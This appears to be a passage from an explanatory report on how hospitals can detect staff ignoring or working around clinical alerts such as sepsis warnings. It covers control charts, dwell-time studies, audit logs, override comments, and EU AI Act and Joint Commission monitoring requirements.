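Later diagnoses help show which alerts were correct, since many patients whose alerts staff ignored will eventually meet the criteria for sepsis. But diagnoses will miss some patients with sepsis who recover on antibiotics that a doctor prescribed for something else, and may miss others who die with a different cause on the death certificate. A correct alert can also look false if staff respond and treat the patient early enough that she never meets the criteria.

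The best remedy is to review a random sample of the alerts that staff ignored. In the example, staff ignore 140 alerts either way, but only five of those are correct with better filtering, compared with 35 with blanket disregard. If clinicians review 30 at random, they should find about one correct alert in the first case and seven or eight in the second. Finding four or more is a reasonable sign of blanket disregard, because it would happen less than 1% of the time with better filtering and about 98% of the time with blanket disregard. At 20 minutes per chart, the review takes ten hours a month.

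Those odds assume that the reviewers are always right, but they will miss some cases of sepsis if nobody ordered the tests that would have revealed it. The hospital could therefore take a small random sample of alerts and send a nurse from outside the ward to examine each patient soon after the alert, whatever the ward staff do. Reviewers who work from charts should judge each alert before they see how staff responded, because knowing the response may influence their verdict.

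### Baselines, control charts and time to abandonment

A control chart plots the response rate each month against limits that chance alone would rarely cross. If the baseline rate is p and there are n alerts in a month, the usual limits are

p ± 3 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With a baseline of 60% and 200 alerts, the limits are about 50% and 70%, so a month at 30% would stand out at once. A slow decline is harder to see, because a rate that falls by one percentage point a month takes about 11 months to cross the lower limit. Many charts also signal a change after eight consecutive months on the same side of the baseline, which can catch a slow decline somewhat sooner.

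The formula treats every alert as a separate decision, but one nurse may receive 20 of the 200 alerts and close them all out of habit. The rate will therefore vary more than the formula implies. The hospital can allow for this by basing the limits on the variation it observed during the baseline months.

A chart can't detect disuse that began before the baseline, so the hospital should also check which alerts have the lowest response rates, whether or not those rates are changing.

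Time-to-abandonment models, known in statistics as survival analysis, track individual users instead of the monthly average. Their main advantage is separating people who stopped using the tool from people who left the hospital. Suppose 100 clinicians start using a tool. Ten stop during the first month, and another ten move to other hospitals at the end of it. In the second month, 16 of the remaining 80 stop. Since 90% of users continued through the first month and 80% of those still at the hospital continued through the second, the estimated share who keep using the tool for two months is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Counting the ten who moved as having stopped would lower that figure to 64%.

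The hospital also has to define when a doctor has stopped using the tool. Ten unanswered alerts in a row is a better definition than a gap in time, because a doctor on leave has no alerts to answer. A doctor who answers 30% of alerts at random would ignore the next ten only about 3% of the time.

### Dwell time

Dwell time is how long an alert stays on the screen before the user closes it. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) measured it for 1.2 million pop-up alerts that 3,796 doctors and other prescribers at Duke saw over 17 months. The prescribers closed 67% of alerts about inpatients in under three seconds, and 39% of those about outpatients.

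Doctors often close alerts too quickly to have read every word. One of the most common alerts, a reminder to enter a patient's dosing weight, is 36 words long. Reading it would take nine seconds at an ordinary speed of about four words a second, but the median dwell time for inpatient alerts of that kind was 2.1 seconds. However, a doctor who has seen the reminder 50 times doesn't need to read it again, so a short dwell time can mean either that she recognised the alert or that she ignored it.

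Safety alerts stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, twice as long as other alerts. Prescribers may have taken the safety alerts more seriously, but those alerts were also rarer and more likely to require a typed answer or a changed order. For inpatients, prescribers took a median of 2.2 seconds to accept an alert and 2.5 seconds to cancel one. Accepting therefore seems to have been as automatic as cancelling, which casts some doubt on acceptance as a sign that prescribers considered the alert.

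Changes in the dwell time of a single alert may be more informative. When Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, its median dwell time was ten seconds for two months, then fell to six seconds and stayed there. Doctors may have become quicker at filling in the form or begun to pay less attention. Elias and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not link dwell time to changes in care. The pattern suggests that a baseline from the first two months would make almost any alert seem to decline.

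### Following the user after the alert

Hospital record systems also keep access logs of who opened which part of a record, and audit logs of what they viewed, created or changed. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* notes that hospitals have used these logs mainly for security. The logs can also link an alert to what the user did next, even if the user closed the alert.

*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* analyses a trial of blood pressure alerts for kidney patients and suggests that counting only clicks inside an alert can miss much of its effect. Each alert offered ready-made orders. Doctors selected the recommended blood test in 28% of alerts but signed only a third of those orders, so about 9% of alerts led directly to a test. Nobody signed an order for the specialist consultation. Yet 49.9% of patients whose doctors saw the alerts received care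 in line with the advice, compared with 34.6% of patients whose doctors were randomly assigned to have the alerts triggered but not shown. The alerts evidently influenced doctors who then placed their orders outside the alert.

In 283 of the 1,243 alerts, the doctor overrode the advice and promised to repeat the blood pressure measurement. A hospital could check whether the doctor did so by looking for a second reading in the patient's record.

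*Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* uses an even simpler test: whether a medication alert later disappears. Of 11,428 alerts, 56% disappeared. The rate was 81% for alerts about drug interactions and 48% for those about duplicate prescriptions. This test is automatic and doesn't depend on what users click. But an alert can disappear because a course of treatment has ended, and an alert about a duplicate may remain because the doctor intended both prescriptions. Running the alerts in shadow mode for a comparison group would show how many disappear when no one sees them.

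### Screening for malfunctioning alerts

A large hospital has too many alerts to investigate them all. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, describe how the Mayo Clinic narrowed them down. Its hospitals generated 51.1 million alert events in the first half of 2023, of which 93% came from alerts that were passive or never appeared on screen. The team examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts as follows:

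1. They ranked the alerts by number of overrides, then broke the counts down by hospital, department and type of user.
2. They looked for changes in the trend, meaning that an alert's frequency had at least doubled or halved.
3. They took the worst alerts to an existing panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff.
4. When the panel could not explain a change, they held focus groups.

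Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides, so the panel could review the most important ones in a single session. Eight had steady override rates between 86% and 99%. The panel attributed four of these mainly to regulatory requirements, so the hospital may have to keep them however often staff override them.

Overrides of the other three alerts had risen sharply. One of these alerts warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match the patient's infection. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Clinicians and managers explained that the Mayo Clinic had recently stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, which changed the precautions. The clinic had designed the alert for infection-control administrators, but it now interrupted bedside nurses, who thought it was outside their job. Many nurses at the worst-affected site were also new.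 The team recommended sending the alert only to the administrators, but did not report whether overrides then fell.

The doubling rule is too crude to detect silent disuse. In the example of 200 alerts, overrides rise from 80 to 140 a month, an increase of 75%, so the rule would miss even blanket disregard. It would also wrongly flag an alert that fired twice as often while staff responded at the same rate. A control chart of the response rate would flag the first case but not the second.

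### Reading the comments

Some systems let users type a comment when they override an alert. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, a student reviewing overrides happened to notice how frustrated some users sounded in their comments. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then examined the 120 alert rules, out of 282 in use, that had at least ten comments. They read up to 50 comments per rule and checked them against patients' records and the rule's logic. They found that 62 of the 120 rules were broken and another 13 could be improved.

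An alert for low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin also fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which means that the blood sample had spoiled. Correcting this cut the alerts from 977 a week to 474. One user replied "you are stupid" to another alert, which prompted doctors to prescribe a beta blocker to patients already taking carvedilol, because carvedilol wasn't classed as a beta blocker in the alert's rules.

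A rule counted as broken if just one alert fired contrary to its logic, so some of the 62 may have worked well most of the time. Still, the 75 faulty rules were more than a quarter of those in use. Aaron and colleagues also tested whether software could rank the faulty rules first.

| Ranking method | Faulty rules in the top 20 |
| --- | --- |
| Share of alerts that received a comment | 8 |
| Random order (expected) | About 12 |
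| Words and punctuation that suggest annoyance | 16 |
| Classifier trained on hand-labelled comments | 17 |

The classifier took much more work than the word list and was barely better. Partners chose to send all comments to the responsible team in a daily email, with the cranky ones highlighted.

Comments can identify rules that have been faulty from the start, unlike methods that look for a change in how often an alert fires. But they come only from people who still care enough to write them. The other 162 rules had fewer than ten comments each, and the comments can't show whether those rules worked well or users had given up on them.

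Other hospitals may have too many comments to read. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff wrote 85,886 in a year. In *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 and two physicians separately summarised 3,919 comments about eight alerts. Five experts rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. GPT-4 scored 3.4 for completeness and the physicians 2.7, while both scored 4.5 for accuracy. The experts found nothing that GPT-4 had invented. Newer models would probably do better.

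However, a summary of the main themes may leave out the most important comment. If 300 people write that the patient declined a vaccine and one writes that the alert misread a test result, only that one person has found a malfunction. Software that flags unusual comments would also be useful. The study also did not test whether hospitals that use such summaries end up with better alerts.

### Separating the causes

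The easiest test is to compare quiet and busy shifts, since it needs only data the hospital already has. Suppose 80 of the 200 alerts come on quiet shifts and 120 on busy ones. If staff answer 44 of the 80 and 16 of the 120, the overall rate is 30%, but the rate on quiet shifts is 55%, close to the baseline. Workload is then the most likely cause. If the rate is 30% on both kinds of shift, the hospital should look for another cause. It should define busy shifts by the number of patients per nurse rather than by time of day, because night shifts also differ in who is working and how tired they are. It should also compare the same people across shifts.

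Withholding some alerts at random tests whether the alert still changes care. If patients get antibiotics equally fast with and without it, the alert is either redundant or ignored. This test needs a lot of data. If the hospital withholds half of its alerts for six months, it will have about 150 correct alerts in each group. Even if the alert raises the share of patients treated promptly from 70% to 80%, the study has only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

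Withholding an alert as a test is hard to justify if staff still use it to find patients they would otherwise miss. It is easier to justify when earlier evidence is weak and staff already ignore most of the alerts. An ethics committee should approve the test, and someone outside the ward can watch the withheld alerts and step in if a patient is clearly deteriorating.

The monthly case reviews can show whether disuse is doing harm. For each correct alert that staff ignored, reviewers should record whether treatment had already started. If 30 of the 35 patients in the example were already being treated, most of the ignored alerts were redundant, and the alert should stop firing for patients on treatment. If only five were, staff ignored correct alerts for 30 untreated patients, and the hospital has a serious safety problem.

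With good usage logs, a hospital can also interview people whom studies of recent users, such as the one in Chicago, can leave out. It can list those who stopped using the tool, contact them within a few weeks and ask about particular patients. It should also interview some people who never started and some who still use the tool, to see whether their complaints differ.

### Traces that workarounds leave

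Workarounds often look like correct use in a simple count, but some of them leave patterns in the detailed records.

| Workaround | Possible trace | Innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overriding a drug cabinet's checks to avoid a queue | Overrides cluster around medication rounds | Several urgent cases at once |
| Scanning copies of patients' barcodes | Scans for several patients within seconds | Patients in the same room |
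| Deferring an alert again and again | Repeated deferrals for one patient | The doctor is waiting for a specialist |
| Inventing required data | The same values for many patients | Rounded measurements |
| Sharing a login | One user active in two places at once | Someone forgot to log out |
| Using an unofficial AI tool | Usually none in the hospital's records | |

The drug cabinets are locked machines that normally release a medicine only after a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on the cabinets, reports that queues can lead nurses to use the emergency override instead. An auditor can search the log for overrides made when there was no emergency.

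Deferrals are harder to interpret. In the kidney trial, doctors had to give a reason for overriding an alert but not for deferring it. After 18 of the 182 deferrals, they deferred the alert again at a later visit. They may have been avoiding the question or had more urgent problems to discuss with the patient. In the tobacco clinics, staff spent about as long per visit postponing the screening alert (52 seconds) as completing it (53 seconds), so postponing it saved almost no time.

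None of these traces proves that someone has worked around the tool. They are better used for choosing where to send an observer.

### Surveillance, small numbers and targets

A system that records every click for patient safety can also be used to discipline staff. If nurses expect this, they have a reason to click to protect themselves, which would distort the data and harm the working atmosphere. A hospital can reduce the risk by telling staff what it records, replacing names with codes, reporting results only for groups above a minimum size and keeping the data out of performance reviews. Someone outside the line of management can hold the key that links codes to names and invite people to interviews.

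Individual response rates can also be unfair to doctors who receive many alerts. At Duke, the 5% of prescribers with the most alerts received 41% of the total, an average of 169 each per month, while the median prescriber received 12. A doctor who answers a small share of 169 alerts may still answer more than most of her colleagues receive.

A typical prescriber generates too little data for reliable monthly monitoring. If she receives 12 alerts a month and has a baseline response rate of 60%, the control chart signals only when she answers two or fewer. If her true response rate drops to 30%, the chart has only about a 25% chance of detecting the drop in any given month. If all 3,796 prescribers received 12 alerts a month and stayed at 60%, the chart would wrongly flag about 11 of them every month. Pooling six months of data would almost certainly reveal the drop, but by then she would have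 been ignoring most alerts for half a year. Monitoring units monthly and individuals over longer periods is more practical.

Setting a target for the response rate can do more harm than leaving it alone. Suppose a manager sees that staff answer 30% of alerts and orders them back to 60%. If staff have been filtering well, they already answer 45 of the 50 correct alerts, so at most five of the 60 extra alerts they answer each month will be correct. They could also meet the target by clicking "accept" without reading the alerts, which Duke's dwell times suggest would take about two seconds each. If a hospital wants a target, it should use the share of correct alerts that staff acted on, according to the random case reviews. Staff can't easily inflate this figure because they don't know which cases the reviewers will choose.

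### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "deployers", the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, but the main ones don't apply yet. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers will have to monitor a system's operation according to the provider's instructions, and suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk. They will also have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control the logs. Employers will have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, which partly addresses the concern about surveillance.

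The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties.

| Type of high-risk system | When the deployers' duties apply |
| --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
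| Systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if already in use |

An AI sepsis model that is legally a medical device would usually come under the 2028 date. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirms that medical technologies remain subject to the high-risk rules, although the industry body had argued for regulating them under existing device law. A simple alert that adds up points may not meet the Act's definition of AI, which covers systems that infer how to generate their outputs.

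Companies that supply high-risk systems must also collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72*. Deployers may provide some of this data. The Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027, including a template for the monitoring plan. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

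Neither article explicitly requires anyone to measure whether users respond to a system's output. A hospital might therefore comply while staff ignore every alert, as long as the software runs as the provider intended. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short to detect gradual disuse. At the hospital in Seoul, overrides of medication alerts began to rise only after about a year, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months would have lost the baseline before the rise began.

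On 17 September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued guidance on the use of AI. National Law Review describes it as voluntary and as the first formal framework of its kind from an American accrediting body. It recommends that hospitals test AI tools locally before using them and monitor their performance continuously, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings*. CHAI says that hospitals can interpret the guidance to suit their circumstances.

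In 2026 the Joint Commission added a certification for hospitals that can show, among other things, that they have monitoring processes, as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports. The certification is also voluntary, according to 24x7. A hospital that already monitors accuracy for it could also measure how staff respond to correct alerts with little extra work, because the same case reviews can supply both figures.
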